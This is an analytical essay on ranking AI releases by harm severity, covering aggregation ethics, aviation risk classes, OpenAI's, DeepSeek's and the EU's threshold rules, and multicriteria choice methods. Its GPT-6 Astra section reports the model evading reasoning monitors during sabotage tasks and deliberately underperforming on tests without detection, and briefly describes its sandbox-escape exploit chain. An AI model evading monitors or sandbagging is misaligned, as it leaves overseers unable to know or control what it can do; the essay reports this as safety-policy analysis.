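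Any view of this kind needs a rule for when a claim is too small to count against a greater one. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) proposes that the smaller claim counts if morality would allow a person to save themselves from the smaller harm instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. For example, paraplegia counts against death because someone may avoid becoming paraplegic instead of saving a stranger's life, but a headache doesn't, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one. This test gives a reason for where the line falls, although people will disagree about the cases in between.

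Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list. Respondents said whether, if there were enough cases of paraplegia, one should prevent them instead of saving a young adult's life. They then answered the same question about headaches.

| Answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes for paraplegia, no for headaches | 63.9% |
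| No for both | 31.2% |
| Yes for both | 4.1% |
| No for paraplegia, yes for headaches | 0.8% |

Only the first pair of answers fits limited aggregation, and only 4.1% of respondents thought both harms could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative, even of philosophers. In the study he cited in his review of Temkin, only a minority held this combination of views.

For AI releases, the view implies that no amount of user convenience could justify a death. But Voorhoeve considers only cases where a public body relieves naturally occurring harms and the outcome of each choice is known for certain. A developer that releases a model helps cause the harm, and usually knows only how likely it is.

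### Headaches and speed limits

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that enough headaches can outweigh a death. His first argument is a spectrum argument that runs from death through mutilation, broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches, so the doubts about spectrum arguments apply to it too.

Norcross's other argument is about speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, yet most people don't think the government has a duty to impose it. Some readers replied that he had convinced them to support the lower limit. He answers that the same reasoning would apply to 40 or 30 miles per hour, or to a ban on private cars.

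Norcross also looks for differences that would make the speed limit acceptable and a death for headaches unacceptable:

- We can't identify the people who die because of a higher limit. Norcross replies that destroying a city with a bomb is no better because it stops anyone from finding out who was still alive there.
- Drivers benefit from the higher limit and accept the risk. But some victims are children, pedestrians or people who die from the extra pollution.
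- A higher limit lets people die, whereas the headache case involves killing someone. But Norcross argues that this helps only if one killing is worse than any number of deaths that we merely allow. If killing is, say, a hundred times worse, enough headaches could still outweigh it.

These replies weaken but don't remove the earlier objection that road users, unlike the victims of a cyberattack, mostly run the risk in return for a benefit. Most road users may reasonably think the time saved is worth a tiny risk, which is different from asking one person to die so that strangers can avoid headaches.

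*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) uses small risks of death to compare one death with many headaches. It seems better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because those risks add up to five expected deaths. It also seems better for each of the five million to run that risk than to have a moderate headache for a day. If both judgments are right, one death is better than five million headaches.

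Someone who wants to keep limited aggregation has to reject one of these judgments. They could say that each person at risk has only a weak claim, so the risks shouldn't add up to outweigh a certain death. But a developer that reasoned this way might ignore five expected deaths because they were spread over five million users. Or they could say that nobody should accept even a one-in-a-million risk to avoid a day's headache, although people seem to take such risks all the time.

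### When an added death makes a release look safer

Limited aggregation has a further problem when one option causes harms of different sizes. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) points out that "the strongest competing claim" can mean either the strongest claim in the whole situation or the strongest claim on the opposing side. His examples are about rescues, but they also apply to releases, since choosing one release spares the people whom the other would have harmed.

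Suppose that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, but mild impairments don't count against a death. Release F would cause 100 mild impairments, and release G would cause ten severe ones. The 100 mild impairments outweigh the ten severe ones, so G is safer. Now suppose F would also kill one person. If a harm counts only when it can be weighed against the worst harm under either release, the mild impairments no longer count. That leaves one death for F against ten severe impairments for G. The severe impairments outweigh the death, so adding a death to F makes it rank as safer than G.

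In Tomlin's own version, a lifeboat crew is on its way to save the 100 people when it hears that someone among them is dying. The crew's ethics adviser then says to turn round and save the other group. Tomlin thinks adding a claim to a group should never make it less worth saving.

We could instead count a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the worst harm on the other side. Suppose F would kill one person and G would cause ten severe impairments, which only just outweigh the death, so F is safer. Now suppose F would also cause one mild impairment, and G a billion. F's mild impairment is serious enough to count when compared with a severe impairment, but G's billion are too minor to count when compared with a death. F's single mild impairment could therefore make G look safer, even though G would cause a billion of the same injury.

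Tomlin tries two more rules, finds counterexamples to both, and suspects that no rule of this kind can avoid every such result. He was prepared to accept the view until he found these cases, but now thinks we have to either add up all claims or find another form of limited aggregation. The debate is still open. Mann, in *The relevance view*, replies to Tomlin and defends a version of Voorhoeve's position. A more recent thesis, which Mann (2026) summarises, does the same.

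The view also leads to odd budget choices. Tomlin describes a hospital that can cheaply save a dying person, treat a few severe impairments at very high cost, or treat a great many mild ones cheaply. If mild impairments don't count because a life is at stake, the hospital saves the dying person and spends everything else on the few severe cases. But once that person is saved, their claim is no longer a reason to ignore the mild impairments. A developer could make the same mistake with its safety budget. If a cheap filter blocks the most dangerous requests, the danger of those requests is no reason to ignore more common harms when spending what is left.

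### How aviation ties severity to probability

Aviation regulators judge a failure by its likelihood as well as its severity. They sort failures into classes by severity, and the more severe the class, the less likely the failure must be. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the classes are no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, according to the training company Sassofia (2023).

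According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for aircraft that take off vertically allow a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours but, in the category with the strictest standard, a catastrophic one only once in a billion. Catastrophic failures therefore have to be a million times rarer. The two limits would allow the same expected harm if a catastrophe were a million times as bad, so they work much like a large but finite weight on catastrophes.

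An invented schedule shows how this could work for AI releases:

| Deaths in one event | Highest permitted yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 to 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 10 million |

This schedule rejects a 1% chance of 99,000 deaths and allows a one-in-a-billion chance of 100,000, reversing both verdicts of the severity-only rule. It also allows X and rejects Y, so a tiny difference in the chance of a disaster no longer settles the choice by itself. Once an option is within every limit, the developer can compare the remaining harms and benefits in the usual way.

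P fails because its risk is 1,000 times the limit for its class. Q also fails, since it is almost certain to kill someone each year. We can't tell from the schedule which is safer, and a developer that has only these options should release neither.

The limits still jump between classes. The schedule allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of 9,999 deaths, or about one expected death a year, but only 0.001 expected deaths a year from an event that kills 10,000. More classes or a continuous formula would make the jumps smaller. As with limits on each category of harm, small risks can add up. An aircraft with 100 independent ways to fail catastrophically, each with a one in a billion chance per flight hour, would have a total chance of catastrophic failure of about one in 10 million per flight hour.

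Nobody can confirm a rate of one in a billion by testing alone, because 95% confidence would require about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers can instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in a given hour is one in 10 billion. A shared cause, such as a fire that destroys both parts, would make this figure far too low.

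The rules therefore don't rely entirely on probabilities. The FAA's guidance includes a no-single-failure requirement. The earlier edition, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), says that single failures should not prevent continued safe flight and landing, and that a fail-safe design usually needs at least two safeguards. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA accepts that nobody can determine the probabilities and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

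An AI developer could copy this approach by requiring at least two separate safeguards against the most severe harms, whatever the estimated risk. The calculation would be harder to copy because, unlike failures of aircraft parts, filter failures can be caused by an attacker who gets past one filter and keeps looking for a prompt that also gets past the next. Multiplying the two filters' failure rates could then make the risk look much smaller than it is.

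## How do AI developers and regulators use severity thresholds?

Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each class of failure. OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek instead base their thresholds on what a model can do, which is easier to test than the chance of a disaster. When a model reaches a stated level of capability in a dangerous field, the company must strengthen its safeguards or limit access before release. Such a threshold rarely forbids release, so it is more like a condition the developer has to meet than a pass/fail limit.

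### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds for a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
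- Severe: the harm would meet the definition above.
- Net new: nobody could cause it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once the process had started.

Under these criteria, the framework would probably set a threshold for option P's risk and none for option Q's, although Q's expected deaths are five times as high. P's attack would kill 100,000 people at once, so it counts as severe. Q kills 50 people a year, one at a time, and would take 20 years to reach a thousand deaths. A developer could also notice the deaths and withdraw Q. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severity so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms.

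Three fields currently meet the criteria, and each has two thresholds.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
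| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI classes a capability as High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and as Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new" route with no ready precedent. It thus presents the step from High to Critical as a change in the kind of attack that becomes possible, while defining severe harm the same way at both levels.

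Crossing a threshold in one field is enough to trigger the rule. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before its release, whatever its levels in the other fields. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against acting on its own before OpenAI staff can use it at scale. In self-improvement, High requires only better security to prevent theft of the model.

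The Critical threshold is stricter because safeguards must be in place during development, even for a model OpenAI never plans to release. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development". This is the closest the framework comes to a prohibition, but the halt ends once OpenAI has worked out an adequate standard and met it.

The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI later dropped because they had played no part in its decisions.

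### What can count in favour of a release

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the model's capabilities, how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, and the risk already posed by other companies' models. These factors do not include the model's usefulness or its results on other kinds of harm, so C's low rate of harmful advice would not help it if its cyber risk were too high.

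Usefulness still has an indirect influence. The committee aims to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible, so it has a reason to prefer a filter or restricted access over a delay. It sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them.

The framework gives no number for "sufficiently". If safeguards cut P's yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, nobody could tell from the framework whether that was enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, makes the same complaint and concludes that the document isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. This seems right about what outsiders can check, but the framework does commit OpenAI to a procedure, including a written report on the safeguards and the remaining risk.

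OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a reason for relying on safeguards rather than bans. The company expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from the capabilities it tracks. A model that can find flaws in software can help people repair software as well as attack it, so a ban would also take the capability away from defenders.

### GPT-6 Astra crosses the Critical threshold

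On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. It also said government agencies and some outside safety organisations would test the model.

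By then, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that made stronger safeguards urgent. Smaller-scale work continued under the new controls, and on 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run it had held back for longer.

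On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Experts had set the model to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack. When someone opened a web file, the attack broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The model also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

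In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, and it released the model two days later. Astra refuses advanced cyber requests from most users. A small group of testers got access to those capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. The rule for the most dangerous level therefore led to a delay of a few weeks and two deployment options with different access.

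OpenAI warned that the restrictions would also sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even outside cybersecurity, because a monitor can stop the model if its reasoning or actions look unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then have to review the action, while for developers using the API the task ends, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development is debatable. Its April 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August it announced a rewrite, described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but this had apparently not replaced the April 2025 version by 1 September. A literal reading of the rule would have required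 a complete halt, unless the stricter controls of August count as the missing standard, in which case OpenAI could continue its work under them.

The timing makes this harder to judge. For more than three weeks, OpenAI's official position was that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By the time it declared the model Critical, it had also declared the safeguards sufficient, so there was never a public period when the strictest rule clearly applied.

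One of those safeguards, the monitoring of Astra's reasoning, can be evaded. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI thinks this danger may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also relies on Astra being less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. That is a reasonable defence as long as training prevents most bad behaviour. But people would need the monitoring most if training failed badly enough for Astra to hide what it was doing, and that is also when the monitoring would be weakest.

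OpenAI has since extended its reviews beyond these thresholds. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company now also writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI mentions GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back under its safety standards, so a developer can decline to release a model without a rule that forbids every model above a certain capability.

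### Capability as a stand-in for harm

OpenAI's capability tests are meant to find the most a determined attacker could get out of a model, so testers use a version that almost never refuses, with the best settings and supporting software available. This makes sense for a threshold, because safeguards can fail and the company needs to know what the model could do without them. But it means the threshold classifies models rather than deployment options.

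If A, B and C are one model with three different filters, they would all have the same capability level, even though C fulfils three times as many disallowed cyber requests as A. Only the later review of the safeguards could distinguish them. If they are three different models, C may be the least capable. The 6% of requests it fulfils could then give attackers only help they could find elsewhere, while the 2% that A fulfils could include new ways to attack a power grid.

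A model above a threshold may also be safer to release than one below it. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only at the High level, refused 59%, so Sol failed to refuse about 4.8 times as many. Given the same requests and no other protections, Astra would do more harm only if its failures were on average more than 4.8 times as harmful as Sol's. That could well be true, since Astra is much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

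These figures aren't enough to determine which release is more dangerous. They come from requests meant to defeat the model's refusals, and both models have further safeguards that may catch what the model doesn't refuse. But the figures are more informative than knowing only that one model was rated Critical and the other High.

The threshold for self-improvement is another step removed from harm, because faster AI research does not injure anyone by itself. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities could then appear faster than people could find and control the risks, including the risk of losing control of the system. One of the two tests for Critical requires research to stay five times as fast for several months, so OpenAI could not confirm that a model had passed it until months after the acceleration began. The other test, whether the model is a superhuman research scientist, should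 give an earlier warning.

### Deciding when a model is near the line

A result near a threshold is often hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on these and also found two previously unknown flaws.

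Twenty tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model's true rate were 50% and the tasks were independent, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points, so two runs could easily differ by 15 points or more. The definition of Critical also contains words that no test can make exact. It requires a model to exploit flaws in "many" well-protected systems, but experts examined Astra on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI made its final decision by judging all the evidence, as its framework allows.

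A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming in tests. Under the framework, OpenAI should either find a way around this or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. This precaution matters more now because Astra underperformed in tests when told to, and OpenAI's monitors did not detect it.

OpenAI acts before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. It strengthened its controls when it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical, and in February 2026 it had treated an earlier model as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before determining whether the model needed them.

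A developer can act on much weaker evidence when a threshold triggers mild safeguards than when it triggers a ban. Suppose that releasing a Critical model without extra safeguards would cause 100 units of expected harm, and that either the safeguards or a ban would prevent all of it. If the safeguards cause delay and inconvenience equivalent to 1 unit of harm, they are worthwhile once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 1%. If a ban would lose benefits equivalent to 50 units, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

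This argument assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevented only half of the harm, a model that is certainly Critical would still cause an expected loss of 50 units, and a ban might be better. A developer who relies on safeguards needs good evidence that they will hold, as well as evidence about what the model can do.

### Acceptable risk under the EU Code

Under the EU Code of Practice, a company normally defines risk tiers for each large-scale risk. It must describe them in terms of what a model can do, and can add other measures such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the current model has reached. Companies can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable.

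The company then has to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and it may go ahead only if they all are. One unacceptable risk therefore stops a release, even if the results on other risks are good. Here too the stop can be temporary, because the company can add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, or keep it off the market, and then assess the risks again.

The Code leaves each company to decide what is acceptable and to justify its decision. A company that expects great benefits from a model could take them into account when it sets its criteria. Two companies could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both follow the Code, if each could defend its criteria.

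### DeepSeek's conditions for public downloads

DeepSeek publishes many of its models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers. On 3 December 2026 it released a 12-page summary of its rules for managing severe risks. The rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

The policy treats a download and an online service as separate releases, each with its own assessment. DeepSeek can put filters on its own website, but it can't include them with the weights or make people keep them. When it plans to publish a model's weights, it therefore tests the model without those filters, as Exame reports in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). This means a model can pass the assessment for the website but fail the one for download. DeepSeek writes that the question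 is more often through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, and seldom whether to release it.

For downloads, DeepSeek sorts models into three levels by comparing them with those that already exist. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives these conditions:

| Level | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety assessment |
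| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis of the risk, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the most capable models of any kind | The committee approves, and the analysis finds and records a safety margin below the red line |

DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk it considers unacceptable. It makes the comparison separately for each of the four areas, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still be L3 in cybersecurity, which alone is enough to block the download unless there is a safety margin. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

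L3 is closer to a prohibition than OpenAI's High level, because the default at L3 is not to release the model. The stricter default suits DeepSeek's releases because DeepSeek can't recall files that people have already copied, whereas OpenAI can tighten a filter or withdraw a model after a problem appears.

The levels move as other companies release models. Suppose that on some cyber test the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the frontier models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is then L2. If another company releases an open-weight model that scores 70, a DeepSeek model with the same 65 becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. This is partly reasonable, since attackers could download the stronger model anyway, but a moving baseline can let the total risk grow. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by comparing a model's help with the tools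 available in 2021.

The red lines could limit such growth if they stayed fixed. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says that they rest mainly on expert judgment and on an international discussion that has only begun. DeepSeek also keeps its record of the safety margin internal, so outsiders can't tell how wide the margin is. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, product and operations as well as safety, law and policy. Liu, who wrote the report on the three levels, says it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

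*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had an independent organisation, 安远AI, assess the severe risks of its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and that the results came out on 25 November. If DeepSeek published such an assessment for every L3 model before release, outsiders could judge the safety margin much better.

DeepSeek says it continues to publish weights because this speeds up research, helps the economy, makes models more transparent and strengthens society's defences. It has not named any model that it intends to withhold. These reasons explain why the policy sets conditions instead of a ban, but they are not among the reported conditions for L3, so a useful model without a safety margin should still fail them.

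### Harms without a threshold

A harm that has no threshold can't trigger a rule based on severity thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a threshold for persuasion. It would have rated a model Critical if the model's content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

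OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit its framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions. The company addresses these problems through rules for its models' behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. The blogger thezvi accepts that society has to respond too, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the risk.

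The definition counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a model that helped someone steal an election might not qualify, even if the result lasted for decades. Persuasion also tends to work gradually and through many people's choices, which makes it hard to trace a particular harm to it. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could set a precise threshold for persuasion, but the harm could still be large.

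DeepSeek, the EU Code and OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework, by contrast, all include harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks. A release that was much more manipulative than its predecessor could therefore go unflagged under one of OpenAI's documents but require an assessment under another.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no High or Critical threshold for nuclear weapons, although the harm would be severe. OpenAI gives two reasons. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the risk, and building a bomb also requires material that is very hard to obtain. OpenAI treats nuclear weapons as a research category, in which it works on better tests and on understanding the danger. It says it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model could significantly help someone build a nuclear weapon.

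Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, is another research category. It bears directly on unauthorised actions, one of the three dimensions on which A, B and C differ. OpenAI says it does not yet understand this threat well enough to set a threshold. However, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against a misaligned model when the model is High or Critical in one of the three tracked fields, so a dangerous cyber capability can lead to a review of unauthorised actions. A model that often exceeded its permissions but stayed below High in every tracked field would not require this report.

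## How can a release be chosen when none is safer overall?

Severity thresholds can rule out some releases, but more than one may pass, and each may be safer than the others in some way. In the invented example, A fulfils the smallest share of disallowed cyber requests (2%, against 4% for B and 6% for C). B takes the fewest unauthorised actions (1 per 1,000 runs, against 3 for A and 2 for C), and C gives harmful advice least often (5 times per 10,000 conversations, against 10 for A and 15 for B). A developer can still make a reasonable choice among them, but it needs to know what kind of difficulty it faces and what each method of choosing assumes.

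### Testing whether two releases are equally safe

The earlier test of whether A and B are equally safe used A+, the version of A with slightly less harmful advice. If A and B were equally safe, any improvement to A would make it safer than B, so if A+ is not safer than B, A and B are not equally safe. The same test works on another dimension. A′ is identical to A except that its cyber rate is 1.9% instead of 2%. An evaluator who could not rank A and B would probably still not call A′ safer than B.

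The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to work on preferences in the 1950s. The argument's best-known example comes from Joseph Raz and involves a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career would not settle the matter.

The argument has three premises: neither A nor B is safer than the other, A′ is safer than A, and A′ is not safer than B. Nobody can dispute that A′ is safer than A, so a critic has to challenge one of the other two.

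One critic may say that one release is safer and we just don't know which. Suppose the evaluator gives A a 50% chance of being safer than B, and gives A′, with the cut to 1.9%, a 51% chance. The evaluator would still hesitate to call A′ safer, even if one of the two releases had been safer all along, so this hesitation is weak evidence that A′ is not safer than B. Another critic may say that "safer overall" is vague, so it is indeterminate which release is safer. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness, and gives separate arguments against it.

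The most useful question for a developer is what further information would settle the comparison. The rates in the example are exact, but they don't show how often a fulfilled cyber request leads to a successful attack, or how often bad advice injures someone. If knowing this would decide between A and B, the developer should try to find it out. If evaluators agree on all such facts and still can't rank the two, more testing won't help much, because the difficulty is how to weigh the harms.

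### Parity

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that "equally creative" seems wrong too, yet we can compare them.

Chang argues that A and B are comparable by using a chain of small steps. For releases, we start with a version of A that fulfils 90% of disallowed cyber requests, which is clearly less safe than B. We then lower that rate by a tenth of a point at a time until we reach A, after 880 steps. Chang's principle is that such a small change on one dimension can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So A and B must be comparable. If neither is safer and they are not equally safe, they are on a par.

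This resembles the paradox of the heap. Someone who thinks that one grain can make the difference between a heap and a non-heap, or that it is vague which grain does, can say the same about a tenth of a percentage point. So the principle may still be true, but it is not a secure basis for a new relation.

Releases on a par are incomparable if "incomparable" means only that neither is safer and they are not equally safe. Chang uses the word more narrowly, for things that are not better, worse, equal or on a par. The distinction matters to her because she thinks a justified choice requires a comparison. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang, 2005), she agrees, roughly, that choosing either of two options on a par is rationally permissible.

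The economist Amartya Sen proposed a less demanding standard, under which a choice is justified if no available option is better. A developer may then choose either A or B, whether they are on a par or incomparable in Chang's narrow sense, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether parity exists. But the standard only compares the options with each other, so an option can meet it and still be too dangerous to release.

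A developer that applies the standard repeatedly can also end up with a worse release than it started with. Suppose it replaces A with B, because A is not safer than B, and later replaces B with a version of A that fulfils 2.2% of cyber requests, because B is not safer than that version either. The standard permits both switches, but A dominates the final release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to this problem. John Broome's reply is that choosing B over A also commits one to choosing B over anything worse than A, unless one disowns the earlier decision. A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping a list of releases it could still offer and rejecting any candidate that one of them dominates.

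### A range of weights

Evaluators who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range. One option is then safer than another only if it ranks as safer on every set of weights in the range, as in Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of incomparability.

With the original divisors, A is ahead of B by 1/3 on cyber requests and on harmful advice, and behind by 2/3 on unauthorised actions. If the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, in that order, A is safer when

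(w₁ + w₃)/3 > 2w₂/3

Since w₁ + w₃ = 1 − w₂, this is true exactly when w₂ is less than one third. The other pairs work the same way.

| Verdict | When it is true |
|---|---|
| A is safer than B | Unauthorised actions weigh less than 1/3 |
| B is safer than C | Harmful advice weighs less than 1/3 |
| C is safer than A | Cyber requests weigh less than 1/3 |

Three weights that add up to 1 can't all be below one third, so no single set of weights produces the cycle.

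Suppose the evaluators all agree that cyber requests should have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A is then safer than C whatever the other two weights are, so they can rule out C. A and B remain, because A is safer if unauthorised actions have a weight of 0.2 and B is safer if they have a weight of 0.4. The evaluators then only need to decide whether the weight for unauthorised actions should be above or below a third.

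A small improvement may not settle a comparison. Cutting A's cyber rate to 1.9% gives a lower-risk version, A′. If cyber requests weigh 0.5, B is safer than A once unauthorised actions weigh more than 0.333, and safer than A′ once they weigh more than about 0.342. A′ is still less safe than B on many of the admissible weightings. Even a cyber rate of zero would not make A safer on all of them, because B would still be safer if cyber requests weighed 0.4 and unauthorised actions 0.6.

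The options should be compared on one set of weights at a time. When the weight on cyber requests is between 0.4 and 0.6, A's score ranges from 0.467 to 0.733 and C's from 0.6 to 0.867. These ranges overlap, even though A is safer on every set of weights. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed a rule that calls one item better only if its whole range of value lies above the other's. This rule would fail to rank A above C. Chang rejects it because it conflicts with basic principles of comparison.

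The divisors must also stay fixed for the range of weights to be reliable. If option D's 12% cyber rate raised the cyber divisor from 6% to 12%, C would be safer than A whenever cyber requests had a weight below 0.5, so a range of 0.4 to 0.6 would no longer eliminate C.

A computer can handle cases with more options and dimensions by drawing many sets of weights at random. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), introduced in 1998, does this and reports how often each option comes first, along with the average of the weights that put it there. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) explains that SMAA finds the weights that would justify choosing each option, which reverses the usual procedure of choosing weights and then calculating a ranking.

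If all weights are equally likely, A, B and C each come first a third of the time. When A comes first, the average weights are 0.59 for cyber requests, 0.15 for unauthorised actions and 0.26 for harmful advice, so someone who supports A can check whether these match their own priorities. If the weight on cyber requests must be between 0.4 and 0.6, A comes first two-thirds of the time and B one third. The two-thirds figure is A's share of the allowed weights, not the probability that A is safer, and it depends on the choice to treat all those weights as equally likely.

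### Limits on each dimension

A developer may instead set a pass/fail limit on each dimension, perhaps because a limit is harder to argue away than an estimate. If the limits are 5% for cyber requests and 2.5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs, C fails on cyber requests and A fails on unauthorised actions, so only B passes. If the developer also set a limit of 12 cases of harmful advice per 10,000 conversations, B would fail too, leaving nothing to release.

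That is a legitimate result, since limits should be able to prevent every release. But it can depend on small changes to the limits. For example, raising the limit on unauthorised actions from 2.5 to 3 would let A pass the first two limits. This is another reason to set the limits before seeing the results.

Limits also require precise tests. In a test of 1,000 runs, A would show two or fewer unauthorised actions about 42% of the time and so appear to meet the limit of 2.5. With 10,000 runs, it would still appear to pass about 21% of the time. A cautious developer could require the upper end of the margin of error to be below the limit, but a safe release might then fail if the test were too small.

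Passing the limits does not show that B is safer than A or C. B gives harmful advice three times as often as C, and this difference does not affect the choice if only the first two limits are applied.

### Outranking and vetoes

Outranking methods compare two options at a time, as pairwise majority does, but let a very large gap block a verdict. ELECTRE, a family of such methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, asks whether there is enough support for the claim that one option is at least as good as another. In a simple version for releases, X outranks Y if it meets two conditions:

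- The dimensions on which X is at least as safe as Y have more than half of the total weight.
- X is not worse than Y by the veto threshold or more on any dimension.

With equal weights and no vetoes, A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, which is the majority cycle again. If a gap of 8 cases of harmful advice per 10,000 conversations triggers a veto, B can no longer be judged at least as safe as C, because B gives harmful advice 15 times and C 5 times, a gap of 10. C doesn't outrank B either, because it is safer on only one dimension, so B and C are incomparable.

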